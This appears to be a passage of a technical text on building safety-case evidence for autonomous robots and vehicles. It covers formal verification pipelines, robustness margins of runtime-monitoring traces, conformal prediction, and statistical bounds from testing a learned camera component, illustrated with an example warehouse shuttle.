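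In the default mode, the proof does not show whether the arithmetic is accurate enough for its purpose. One case study covers a monitor that warns when a drone comes too close to other aircraft, using calculations that involve square roots. The verifier proved the one substantial goal in less than a second. The C code therefore raises the alarm exactly when the Copilot version does, but someone still has to show that the alarm comes at the right distance.

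For the drone monitors at NASA's Langley Research Center, the proof was one of three items of evidence. Randomised tests and memory measurements supported the claim that the monitors used a bounded amount of time and memory. Further randomised tests supported the claim that they would not crash or raise exceptions. The proof could not have replaced the timing evidence, because two programs can produce identical outputs even if one is much too slow.

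### From English requirements to the safety case

Whereas CopilotVerifier starts from a specification already in a formal language, Yan and colleagues at the University of York start from English requirements and automate most of the steps from there to the safety case. They assume engineers have modelled the robot's software in RoboChart, a notation for state machines with an exact mathematical meaning, and the safety case already has placeholders for the results.

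1. An engineer rewrites each requirement using one of nine templates. For the gas-hunting robot, the result is "When sys::stop.in occurs, sys::flag.out shall also be seen." The engineer also enters which requirement this is and which claim in the safety case the result will support.
2. A program inserts these details into one of eleven further templates and produces a formal assertion for the appropriate tool.
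3. The tool checks the assertion against the RoboChart model. The model checker FDR handles sequences and timing of events, PRISM handles probabilities, and the theorem prover Isabelle handles deadlocks in models that are too large for FDR or contain real numbers.
4. Another program reads the tool's report and attaches the result to the claim, replacing any earlier one. It records failures as well as successes.

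Yan and colleagues tried the pipeline on four robots.

| Robot | What they checked | Tool | Assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery robot | Running out of battery and getting stuck | PRISM | 3 |
| Painting robot | The high-voltage controller's response to new settings and to a loss of power | FDR | 4 |
| Underwater vehicle | Freedom from deadlock in the component that guards against collisions | Isabelle | 1 |
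| Laptop repair robot | Responses to image requests, and whether the planning software can get stuck | FDR | 4 |

The largest RoboChart model has only 25 states, though variables such as the battery level can make a small model considerably larger. PRISM explored 643,972 states for the mail robot and took about 40 seconds for each of eight positions. Generating the assertions and inserting the evidence took less than 0.7 seconds in every case. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tried the pipeline at industrial scale.

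In a check of the translation, the generated assertions gave the same results in every case as assertions written by hand in earlier studies. This is good evidence that the software fills in the templates correctly, at least for the patterns that occur in these examples.

The engineer still has to rewrite each requirement by hand, which takes five to ten minutes, and has to know the model well enough to name its events correctly. The automation saves three to ten minutes of writing an assertion and one or two minutes of updating the case. On these estimates, an expert who can write assertions directly would save little time on the first run. The larger benefits are probably fewer mistakes in a difficult notation and a safety case that is easy to update. If a check fails, the engineer has to look for the counterexample in the verification tool, because the pipeline does not copy it into the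 safety case. Isabelle's results also still have to be connected to the case by hand.

The pipeline inserts an element that records the method, the claim and the outcome. To complete the evidence record, the team would have to add the assumptions, versions, trusted base and limits.

### True results for weak requirements

The painting robot shows that the formal version of a template can require less than its English wording suggests. One requirement is that the voltage setting shall be set to 0 when the power supply is switched off. The template is again "When … occurs, … shall also be seen", but the formal version only restricts which events may come after the first one. Yan and colleagues point out that this pattern does not require the second event ever to happen. A controller that froze when the power went off, without changing the voltage setting, would pass. Their template for deadlines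 does require the second event within a set time, so choosing it would catch the fault. The software can't make this choice, because it depends on what the requirement is for.

One requirement for the mail robot is that the probability of running out of power at each position away from the charging station must be less than 0.5. PRISM confirmed this for all eight positions. However, if each probability were 0.12, all eight would meet the limit, but the robot would have a 96 per cent chance of running out somewhere. A reviewer who sees eight results of "true" beneath the claim that the robot delivers its mail could easily miss this.

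### Safety cases inside a theorem prover

The York pipeline inserts results into a safety case outside the proof tools. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues instead wrote the case in the theorem prover Isabelle (*Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle*, 2019). Claims in the case can combine ordinary English with links to definitions and theorems. If an author cites a claim that doesn't exist, Isabelle reports an error. When someone edits a definition, Isabelle rechecks everything that depends on it, including the proofs.

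Nemouchi and colleagues use the example of Tokeneer, a security system that unlocks the door to a secure area after checking a user's card and, if necessary, a fingerprint. Its first security requirement states which credentials someone must have presented if the system unlocks the door. To support the claim that Tokeneer meets this requirement, they use a proof and two further claims, that the model of Tokeneer is valid and that the formal requirement correctly expresses the English one. They leave both further claims to informal argument, explaining that such validation is normally informal.

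The example shows why that argument matters. The English requirement also allows for a guard who opens the door with an administrator's card. The theorem covers only entry by ordinary users, as Nemouchi and colleagues state, yet the top claim in their case is that Tokeneer meets the whole requirement. Isabelle can confirm that the links work and the proof is correct, but it can't detect that the theorem covers less than the claim it supports.

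Required fields can also stay empty without causing an error. In the published example, the version and date fields in the entry for the proof are blank, although two other entries give the date of the proof and the name of the person who did it.

Even a system developed with formal methods can behave badly in conditions its developers did not consider. Tokeneer's original developers used formal methods and passed an independent assessment at the fifth of seven assurance levels. Nemouchi and colleagues mention that Woodcock and others later provoked anomalous behaviour in the system by testing it beyond its anticipated use.

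### Evidence that software can read

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a data format, the Formal Safety Assertion, that lets software combine results and block a release that breaks a safety policy. Its six fields are an identifier for the property, a description, a metric, a value, the evidence and the context. The evidence field contains a hash of the tested file and a link to the log. In one example, an image classifier keeps 85 per cent accuracy under a specified attack, and the context field gives the type of network, the dataset and the software version.

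The hash lets a program detect that a result belongs to an older file, which is not possible with the poor record for the braking filter. But the format has no separate fields for assumptions, the trusted base or limits. The author could put some of these in the context field, but only if they think of them. A single value also suits a test score better than a proof, because the important information about a proof is often in its conditions.

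Zhao also gives rules for combining assertions. A "conservative" rule might give two networks that vote on each answer the lower of their robustness scores, but the pair can perform worse than that. For example, networks with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would get a combined score of 0.6. If, out of 100 images under attack, the first network gets 20 wrong and the second gets a different 40 wrong, both are right on only 40. They disagree on the other 60, and if the wrong network is more confident each time and its vote prevails, the pair's actual score is 0.4. A program could therefore apply Zhao's rule correctly to every release and still approve networks that fall below the required score.

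### Keeping track of human judgements

Automation is good at showing that the parts of a safety case fit together and that its results are current, but in each of these approaches people still have to judge whether the formal objects are the right ones.

| Approach | What software can check | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| CopilotVerifier | The C code matches the Copilot specification | Whether the monitor raises the right alarm |
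| York pipeline | The model satisfies the assertion, and the case contains the latest result | Whether the model matches the robot and the template expresses the requirement |
| Safety case in Isabelle | The links work and the proofs still hold after an edit | Whether the theorem covers the whole claim |
| Zhao's assertions | The result belongs to this file and meets the policy | Whether the metric and the rules for combining results are sound |

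The shuttle's maker could connect the filter's evidence record to software of this kind. If a programmer edited the filter, the hash would no longer match, and the software could rerun the proof. But if the yard's owner coated the concrete with a smoother surface on which the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the stopping proof's assumption about the brakes would no longer hold. Every automatic check would still pass because no file would have changed.

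Software can't make such judgements, but it can record who made them and what they looked at. The safety manager's approval of the filter's requirement could include hashes of the English sentence, the formula and the example traces. If anyone changed one of these, the approval would lapse and the software would prompt the safety manager for a new one. The braking assumption could have an expiry date and the name of the person who last measured the brakes on that surface. The certifier would then see that the proof was recent but the brake measurement was out of date, and would know to ask about the measurement.

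## Recording monitoring traces as evidence

The stopping proof assumes that the shuttle's brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², but the last brake test may be months old. A runtime monitor can provide newer measurements by calculating and storing the deceleration each time the shuttle brakes. A certifier can use such a trace only if it comes with a record of which sensors produced it, how accurate they were and how the maker chose the runs.

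### Monitoring a requirement or an assumption

A monitor can check a safety requirement, such as a clearance of at least 2 m, or an assumption on which a proof rests, such as the strength of the brakes. The same run can satisfy one and violate the other. Suppose the shuttle approaches a pallet at 6 m/s on damp concrete, where the brakes achieve only 4 m/s² (all numbers in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source). It needs 4.5 m to stop and starts braking more than 12 m away, so it stops more than 7.5 m from the pallet. A clearance monitor would record a wide margin, but a deceleration monitor would report a violation. The violation matters because the same brakes would need 12.5 m to stop the shuttle from 10 m/s.

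A clearance below 2 m would refute the proof only if every assumption held during that run, because the proof does not apply when an assumption is violated. The shuttle therefore has to log whether each assumption held along with the clearance, or nobody could tell these cases apart afterwards.

### The trace margin

In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) compare two signals that both meet the requirement "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within two time units". One meets it easily, while the other meets it so narrowly that a little noise makes it fail. Both signals receive the verdict "true", so the difference is visible only in their trace margins.

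A tool calculates the margin from the inside of the formula outwards. For a comparison such as *d* ≥ 2, where *d* is the distance to the obstacle in metres, the margin at sample *k* is *d*ₖ − 2. If ρ(*x*, *k*) stands for the margin of *x* at sample *k*, then

ρ(G *x*) = the minimum of ρ(*x*, *k*) over all samples *k*

ρ(F *x*) = the maximum of ρ(*x*, *k*) over all samples *k*

"Always" takes the smallest margin over the trace, and "eventually" takes the largest. If the operator has a time limit, as in F[0,2], only samples within that time count. "Not" reverses the margin's sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. A positive margin means that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative margin means that it violates it. A margin of zero doesn't determine whether the trace satisfies the formula.

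Here is the last second of an approach, with every second sample left out.

| Time before standstill (s) | Recorded distance *d* (m) | Margin of *d* ≥ 2 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

The requirement G(*d* ≥ 2) means that the clearance *d* must always be at least 2 m. The smallest clearance in the recorded trace is 2.3 m, so the margin is 0.3 m. Fainekos and Pappas prove that any trace gets the same verdict if it differs from this one by less than the margin at every sample.

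The calculated margin can understate how much change a trace tolerates. In one of their examples, a signal stays at 0 and must remain either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. It could move by almost 2 in either direction and still comply, but the rules above give a margin of 1. This error is on the safe side. It doesn't arise for the shuttle, because the margin is exact for a satisfied formula built only from "always" and "and".

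Mixing units can cause a worse misunderstanding. If an engineer joins the clearance and deceleration requirements with "and", the tool returns the smaller of the two margins, regardless of units. For margins of 0.3 m and 0.2 m/s², for example, it returns 0.2, which has no clear physical meaning. Reporting a separate margin for each quantity is better.

### Sensor error and the time between samples

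A margin of 0.3 m is useful only if the recorded distances are off by less than 0.3 m. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) includes a theorem that if a change in the signal changes each comparison at most in proportion, it also changes the margin at most in proportion. For the shuttle's clearance the factor is 1, so an error of 0.5 m in the distance changes the margin by at most 0.5 m.

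Suppose the distances in the table came from the camera, which may read up to 1.5 m too high. The true margin could then be −1.2 m, or a clearance of 0.8 m. The stopping proof rules this out if its assumptions held, but then the certifier is relying on the proof and the trace adds nothing. The radar, accurate to 0.5 m, is not accurate enough either, because the true clearance could be 1.8 m. A laser rangefinder accurate to 0.05 m would leave a margin of at least 0.25 m.

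Samples also don't show what happened between them unless there is a limit on how far the machine can move in that time. Fainekos and Pappas show that, under certain conditions on timing, a requirement holds at every moment if the sampled margin is larger than the greatest possible change between samples. At 10 m/s the shuttle travels 1 m in a 0.1 s cycle. The sampled margin of 0.3 m is smaller than this, so the rule can't establish whether the requirement held between samples.

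A simpler argument works for the shuttle. If it only rolls forward and the obstacle does not move, the shuttle is closest to the obstacle at standstill, so no smaller distance can have occurred between samples. The maker has to write this argument down, because it would fail for a moving obstacle such as a forklift.

### Traces that end too early

If the logger had stopped 0.4 s before standstill, the smallest recorded clearance would have been 2.7 m and the margin 0.7 m. Cutting off the end of a trace can raise the measured margin of an "always" requirement but never lower it.

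A trace can even pass because the relevant part is missing. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a condition that must hold from 2.2 to 4.2 seconds. The signal lasts 2.4 seconds, and its last sample is at 2.0 seconds. No sample lies in the required period, so none violates the condition, and the formula evaluates to "true".

*Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* by Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (2009) uses three verdicts for finite traces. The verdict is true if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, false if none does, and unknown otherwise. A faultless trace of the braking filter is therefore "unknown", because the filter might still fail later. A single finite trace can refute an "always" requirement with no time limit, but it cannot confirm one.

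If the requirement has a time limit, an engineer can calculate how long the trace has to be by adding the upper time limits of nested operators (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*). For example, the formula G[0,60](*b* → F[0,2] *s*) requires that for the next 60 seconds, every braking command *b* leads to standstill *s* within two seconds. It needs 60 + 2 = 62 seconds of trace, because the shuttle might start braking at the end of the 60 seconds. After 61 seconds without a violation, the monitor should normally still report "undecided".

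### Showing a reader where to look

A shuttle that logs ten samples a second records 72,000 samples of each signal in two hours. Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues (2022), in *Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties*, observe that most trace-checking tools return only a yes-or-no verdict, so engineers search the trace by hand for the cause of a violation, which is slow and error-prone. They add that some tools offer explanations, but these are either too low-level for engineers to follow or don't cover complex properties.

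One remedy is to show the smallest set of samples that accounts for the verdict. For a violated "always", this can be a single sample. For a violated "eventually within two seconds", it is every sample in those two seconds, because the event must be absent from all of them. A satisfied "always" depends on the whole trace, so no small set explains it, and the most useful sample to show is the one with the smallest margin.

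Beer and colleagues mark the causes of a violation with red dots on the trace. They treat each value of each signal at each moment as a possible cause. A value counts as a cause if changing it would remove the violation, perhaps only after some other values have changed too. Allowing for these other changes matters when several things go wrong at once. If three signals must always be on and all three are off at the start, switching on one of them doesn't remove the violation, but all three should be marked as causes.

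In the earlier trace of a filter that never brakes, the estimate first falls below 14.5 m at 0.2 seconds. The method would place three dots at that moment, on the estimate of 14.4 m, the missing braking command and the missing standstill signal. If the standstill signal had been present, the missing command would not have been a failure. The sample at 0.3 seconds gets no dot because the method explains only the first failure, so an evidence record should also count later failures.

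Finding the exact causes is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Beer and colleagues use an approximation whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the trace and of the formula. In one of their examples, the approximation adds a dot that the definition doesn't justify. They report from experience that such marking, which IBM built into its model checker RuleBase PE, makes counterexamples much quicker to understand, but they give no measurements.

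The dots show why the trace violates the formula, but not the physical cause. The dot on the braking command doesn't distinguish a programming error from a lost message. To find the cause, a reader needs the other logs and ideally video of the same moment, in which the yard's safety manager could see that the "obstacle" was a puddle. If the video runs 0.2 seconds behind the log, a shuttle moving at 10 m/s appears 2 m from where the log places it.

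### What goes into a trace record

The trace needs an evidence record of its own.

| Field | Entry for the shuttle | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Formula and purpose | G(*d* ≥ 2) for each approach, a safety requirement | Citing the trace for a different claim |
| Outcome | Satisfied, with a smallest clearance of 2.3 m and a margin of 0.3 m | Treating a narrow pass like a comfortable one |
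| Sensor | Trackside laser rangefinder, accurate to 0.05 m, independent of the camera | Checking the camera against itself |
| Clocks | Laser, radar, camera and brake computer agree to within 0.005 s | Comparing readings from different moments |
| Monitor | Version 1.3, with the hash of its code and a link to the proof that the code matches the formula | Crediting the result to a different program |
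| Start, end and gaps | From the first estimate to one second after standstill, with no missing samples | Counting missing data as safe |
| Selection | One of 200 approaches drawn at random from the 4,100 in March | Showing only the best runs |

Clock errors can cause a monitor that compares two sensors to miss errors. The shuttle's radar monitor catches every camera error above 1.5 m only if both readings come from the same moment. If the radar reading is 0.05 seconds older than the camera's, the shuttle has moved up to 0.5 m closer, and a camera error of 2 m can go unnoticed. Even an offset of 0.005 seconds adds 0.05 m, so the maker would have to lower the monitor's threshold from 1 m to 0.95 m to still catch every camera error above 1.5 m.

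Timing requirements have margins in seconds. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) defines how to measure how far a trace is from violating a property in time as well as in space. A stop from 9 m/s that takes 1.8 seconds meets a two-second limit with a margin of 0.2 seconds. If the clocks of the brake computer and the wheel sensors could differ by 0.3 seconds, that margin would be no more reliable than a clearance measured by the camera.

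The selection rule, which determines which traces are saved, is the easiest field to neglect. Many loggers save a trace only when triggered, to reduce storage. If the trigger is the monitor's own alarm, the archive contains every false alarm but none of the violations the monitor missed. To find those, the maker also has to keep a random sample of traces from approaches that raised no alarm and check them against an independent sensor.

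The record should point to the stored signals as well as the verdict. If a reviewer later finds the formula was wrong, the maker can run a corrected monitor on the old traces, which takes much less work than driving the approaches again.

### Predicting a violation before it happens

A clearance monitor raises its alarm when the shuttle is already too close. A predictive monitor instead forecasts the rest of the run and estimates the finished trace's margin. The forecast may be wrong, so some of these monitors use conformal prediction, a statistical method that bounds the next error by ranking past ones.

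Suppose the maker has records of 99 past approaches. For each one, the tool takes the final margin it forecast when braking started and subtracts the margin the shuttle achieved. The maker sorts the 99 differences, and the 95th smallest is 0.6 m. On the next approach the forecast is 1.0 m, so the monitor reports a margin of at least 0.4 m, with a probability of at least 95 per cent. If the forecast were 0.5 m, the lower limit would be −0.1 m and the monitor would raise an alarm.

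The 95 per cent comes from ranking the errors of the 100 approaches. If the new approach is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 95 per cent probability of being among the lowest 95. This holds even for a bad forecasting program, which produces a larger limit. But the approaches must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 would have been equally likely. For example, if frost affects the brakes, 99 approaches in July and one in January are not exchangeable.

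*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) applied the method to a simulated F-16 fighter and a self-driving car in the CARLA driving simulator. Strictly, the guarantee requires a fresh set of past runs for each new run. The paper reuses a single set, explaining that fresh sets are impractical, and unnecessary if the reused set is large enough.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average over all approaches. If 4 per cent of them end at the icy corner of the yard, the monitor could be wrong on every one of those and still meet the guarantee. The maker could calibrate the monitor separately for that corner, but would need enough approaches there.

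*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with cases where past runs are not representative. It states that real settings frequently violate exchangeability. Its method gives more weight to past runs that resemble those in the new setting, which requires some data from that setting. The method is meant to learn formulas from traces, so a maker would still have to adapt it for a monitor.

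Zhao and colleagues instead assume that the runs in service differ statistically from the simulated calibration runs by at most ε. One measure they mention is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability in service and its probability in simulation. If this distance is at most 0.03, a forecast limit that holds for 98 per cent of simulated approaches holds for at least 95 per cent of real ones. The shuttle's maker would therefore use the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. If the distance could be 0.05 or more, this calculation would give no usable limit at 95 per cent, however many approaches the maker simulated.

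The difficulty is justifying the value of ε. Zhao and colleagues say that it is often not known exactly in advance, and they treat it as a setting that engineers can adjust to make the monitor more cautious. They tested their algorithms in a drone swarm simulator. A certifier should look for ε among the assumptions in the record and ask what supports the chosen value.

The monitor has two versions. One gives tighter limits on the margin of the whole formula. The other traces a predicted violation to individual comparisons in the formula, and for the shuttle it could report that the clearance will probably fall below 2 m. A maker who wants readable evidence may prefer the second version even if it raises more alarms.

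### Linking uncertainty to operating conditions

A trace is easier to interpret if it also records the light, the rain and the road surface. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses such measurements during operation to calculate how far to trust a neural network. Its example is an automated valet-parking system that, much like the shuttle, brakes when its object detector finds an obstacle within a critical distance.

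The method starts from a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden by another object, and works back through a fault tree to conditions that a sensor can measure. Each condition has numerical boundaries. Heavy rain, for instance, starts at 0.77 cm per hour. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how they influence each other, combines the conditions with the uncertainty about the training data, the detector and its tests. In operation, the network takes the measured conditions and returns a confidence score with a variance.

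A low score is useful to a certifier because it comes with a possible reason, such as fog. But the score depends on the boundaries and on the probabilities in the network, which need their own evidence. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine the boundaries by learning rules from simulation traces. Somebody has to read these rules, because two of them, as printed, contradict each other for a car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather. One rule places speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the operating conditions. The next places speeds above 56.64 km/h inside them if rain is below a limit, with the same limits on light, fog and sun angle.

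### Missed violations, false alarms and silence

With an inaccurate sensor, the maker must choose between missed violations and false alarms. If a radar is accurate to 0.5 m, a monitor that raises an alarm at any reading below 2.5 m misses no clearance under 2 m, but it may also raise one at an acceptable true clearance of 2.9 m. A monitor that waits for a reading below 1.5 m raises no false alarms, but it can miss a true clearance of 1 m. For evidence, it is more honest to use three verdicts and report readings from 1.5 m up to 2.5 m as undecided. The trace with a clearance of 2.3 m would be undecided if it came from the radar.

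False alarms can lead people to ignore a monitor or switch it off. Suppose the camera reads more than 1.5 m too high on one approach in 1,000, and a monitor catches every case but also raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the other approaches. In 10,000 approaches it raises about 210 alarms, of which 10 are real, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. The record should therefore state how often people overrode or disabled the monitor. Missed violations are harder to count because they leave no alarm to investigate, and the system claim has to include their rate as a separate estimate.

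A monitor may also raise no alarm because it had no radar reading to check the camera against. When the radar misses a cardboard box, the log looks the same as on an approach where the camera was accurate, so the monitor should record "no radar reading" as a separate outcome.

A monitor checks only the conditions in its formula. The NASA drone monitors that Scott and colleagues describe could warn of a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, but that check would not detect a failing battery. A report of "no alarms in 4,100 approaches" might cover only the distance to obstacles straight ahead, and the shuttle's rear corner could still have scraped a gatepost on every tenth turn.

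## Testing the learned component statistically

For obstacles that the radar misses, the stopping claim depends on how often the camera network reads more than 1.5 m too high. A test on randomly chosen approaches can put an upper limit on that rate. All numbers for the shuttle in this section are illustrative.

### The test plan

Before the first run, the maker has to decide what counts as a failure, what counts as one trial, which population the trials represent and when the test ends. A maker who settles these points after seeing the results can easily choose definitions that turn a failed test into a pass.

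For the shuttle, a failure is any frame (one camera image with its estimate) in which the estimate is more than 1.5 m above the true distance. The plan also has to count a frame as a failure if the network reports no obstacle, because such a frame has no error to calculate and the worst mistakes would otherwise not be counted. Some overestimates are harmless, for example when the box is 40 m away or the shuttle is already braking. Counting them makes the result pessimistic but avoids arguing about each one. The laser rangefinder that measures the true distance is accurate to 0.05 m, so the tester counts every measured error above 1.45 m.

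A trial is one approach to an obstacle, from the first frame in which the obstacle is visible until the shuttle stops. It fails if any of its frames fails. The plan also has to cover interrupted approaches. If a supervisor presses the emergency stop because the shuttle seems to be braking late, excluding that run would remove the kind of case the test is meant to find.

The population is the set of approaches to which the result will apply. Salako and Muhammad (2026) call this an operational slice in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Their example is city driving by day on dry roads, at junctions with traffic lights, between 10 and 15 m/s and with one software version. In the shuttle's argument, the camera matters most where the radar fails. If only 60 of 3,000 randomly chosen approaches involve obstacles that the radar misses,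 the limit for those obstacles is based on 60 trials and can't be lower than about 4.9 per cent. The maker should therefore draw all 3,000 approaches from those with obstacles that the radar misses.

### Why frames are not trials

The camera takes about 20 frames per approach, so 150 approaches yield 3,000 frames. If none failed, a tester who treated the frames as independent trials would claim that fewer than one frame in 1,000 fails.

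But frames from the same approach are not independent, because they show the same box in the same light through the same dirty lens. Suppose the network fails on every frame in one approach out of 100 and never fails otherwise. Its failure rate per frame is 1 per cent, ten times the claimed limit. Yet the chance of seeing no failures in all 150 approaches is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. A method with 95 per cent confidence should wrongly accept such a network at most 5 per cent of the time.

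Approaches can also depend on each other, for example if the tester drives up to the same box 30 times in one afternoon. Choosing the obstacle, place and time at random for each approach reduces this dependence.

### Calculating the limit

Let *p* be the unknown probability that an approach fails. If the approaches are independent, all *n* of them succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a faultless test would be. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* for which a faultless test has a probability of exactly 5 per cent:

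(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 3,000 approaches this gives about 0.0010. If *k* approaches fail, the tester uses the probability of *k* or fewer failures instead:

the sum of C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for *i* = 0 to *k* equals 0.05

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* approaches out of *n*. The solution is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. For *k* = 0 it is the formula above, and for *k* = 1 the equation becomes

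(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The left side falls as *p* rises, so a computer can find the solution by trying values. With one failure in 3,000 approaches, the solution is about 0.0016.

| Failures | Limit after 3,000 approaches | Approaches needed for 0.001 | Approaches needed for 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 4,742 | 47,437 |
| 2 | 0.0021 | 6,294 | 62,956 |

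The 95 per cent is not the probability that this particular network meets the limit. A certifier should also check which confidence level the maker chose. Kalra and Paddock (2016) mention in *Driving to Safety* that the car industry sometimes uses 50 per cent for vehicle components. At that level, 693 faultless approaches would be enough to claim 0.001.

The calculation assumes that the maker fixed the number of approaches in advance. Suppose the maker plans 2,995 approaches, sees one failure and decides to continue to 4,742, the number in the table for one failure. A network with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 approaches now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent, so the maker can no longer claim 95 per cent confidence.

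### Failures too rare to test for

In a yard with 4,100 such approaches a month, a failure probability of 0.001 would mean about four over-readings a month. At that pace, it takes more than seven months of faultless approaches to show that the probability is below 0.0001, and about 61 years to show that it is below one in a million.

Kalra and Paddock made this calculation for fatal accidents. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

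Aviation sets stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. At that limit, a single test unit would run for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

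Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of a program, *t* hours without failure give only an even chance of another *t* hours without failure. By the same reasoning, 3,000 approaches without failure give about an even chance that the next 3,000 will also be free of failures.

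Repairing each fault as it appears improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first and the remaining ones take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from a command-and-control system. Testing had taken 22 times as long as the estimated mean time to failure when that estimate reached 289 time units, and 70 times as long when it reached 1,054.

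These results apply to testing alone. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes a mailing-list exchange in which Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion for the case where accident-free driving is the only evidence. A maker who wants a lower limit from the same number of real approaches must use other information, and each way of doing so adds assumptions.

### Simulating the difficult cases

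A simulator can run approaches faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a month and a tester could check each in 0.1 seconds, testing would take 16 days instead of the 1.1 million years. They doubted that this would help with real-time systems, which receive many inputs a second and usually need most of their computing power to process them. Checking whether each output is correct also takes time. These objections are weaker for the shuttle, because many computers can simulate approaches at once and the simulator provides the true distance to check each output against.

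Importance sampling further reduces the number of runs needed by simulating difficult scenes more often than they occur in the yard. To correct for this, each failure is weighted by the scene's probability in the yard divided by its probability in the simulation.

Suppose a low sun and a dirty lens coincide in one real approach in 1,000, but in half of 10,000 simulated approaches. Each of these 5,000 runs has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If the network fails in 50 of these runs and in none of the others, the estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.00001. Ordinary sampling would need about five million runs to find 50 such failures.

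The true failure probability could be higher than this estimate. The other 5,000 runs covered ordinary conditions without a failure, but this only shows that the failure probability there is below about 0.0006, which is 60 times the estimate. The method therefore reduces the testing needed to assess failures whose conditions the tester already suspects, but does little to rule out others. The estimate also depends on the weights. If low sun and a dirty lens occur together in one approach in 100, it should be ten times higher.

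The largest added assumption is that the network fails in the simulator whenever it would fail in the yard. The maker can test this by recreating real approaches in the simulator with the same box, light and speed. The probability of a failure in the yard is at most the probability of a failure in simulation plus the probability that the network fails in the yard but passes in simulation. After 300 recreated approaches without such a mismatch, the upper limit on the second probability is about 1 per cent, so no number of simulated runs alone can bring the limit on yard failures below that. Recreating 3,000 approaches without a mismatch would lower the 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but 3,000 faultless real approaches would give the same limit on yard failures without a simulator.

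Simulation is useful only if the maker compares the size of simulated and real errors, as well as passes and failures. If the errors agree to within 0.2 m across many kinds of light and dirt, there is some reason to expect agreement in scenes that nobody recreated. This expectation is an engineering judgement, and the evidence record should list it as an assumption.

Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have applied importance sampling to whole self-driving vehicles, but that these methods typically need validated simulation models or similarly detailed information. They also cite a call for a stronger statistical basis for scenario-based testing's stopping rules, estimates of remaining risk and claims about simulator fidelity.

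### Adding earlier evidence

Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine test results with earlier evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. When the test produces few or no failures, the updated distribution depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors can justify a complete prior.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, need only a statement such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000", and a lowest rate that current technology could achieve. They then search all the priors that fit these statements for the one that gives the least confidence after the test. Let *g* be the target in the statement, θ the prior confidence in it and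 *u* the larger limit that the maker wants to claim. After *n* trials without failure, the worst-case confidence in *u* is

θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *u*)ⁿ]

In this worst case, a system that meets the target only just meets it, and a system that misses the target has a failure rate barely above *u*, where it is most likely to complete the test without a failure by luck.

For the shuttle, let *g* be 0.0001 and *u* be 0.001. To reach 95 per cent confidence in the limit, the maker needs 830 faultless approaches if its prior confidence is 90 per cent, 3,270 if it is 50 per cent, and 5,710 if it is 10 per cent. The last figure is almost twice the 2,995 in the earlier table. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars, where the 275 million miles fall to 69 million with a strong prior belief in a target 100 times better than human drivers, and rise to 476 million with a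 weak one. The Bayesian 95 per cent is a degree of belief about this system, whereas the Clopper–Pearson 95 per cent describes how often a method errs.

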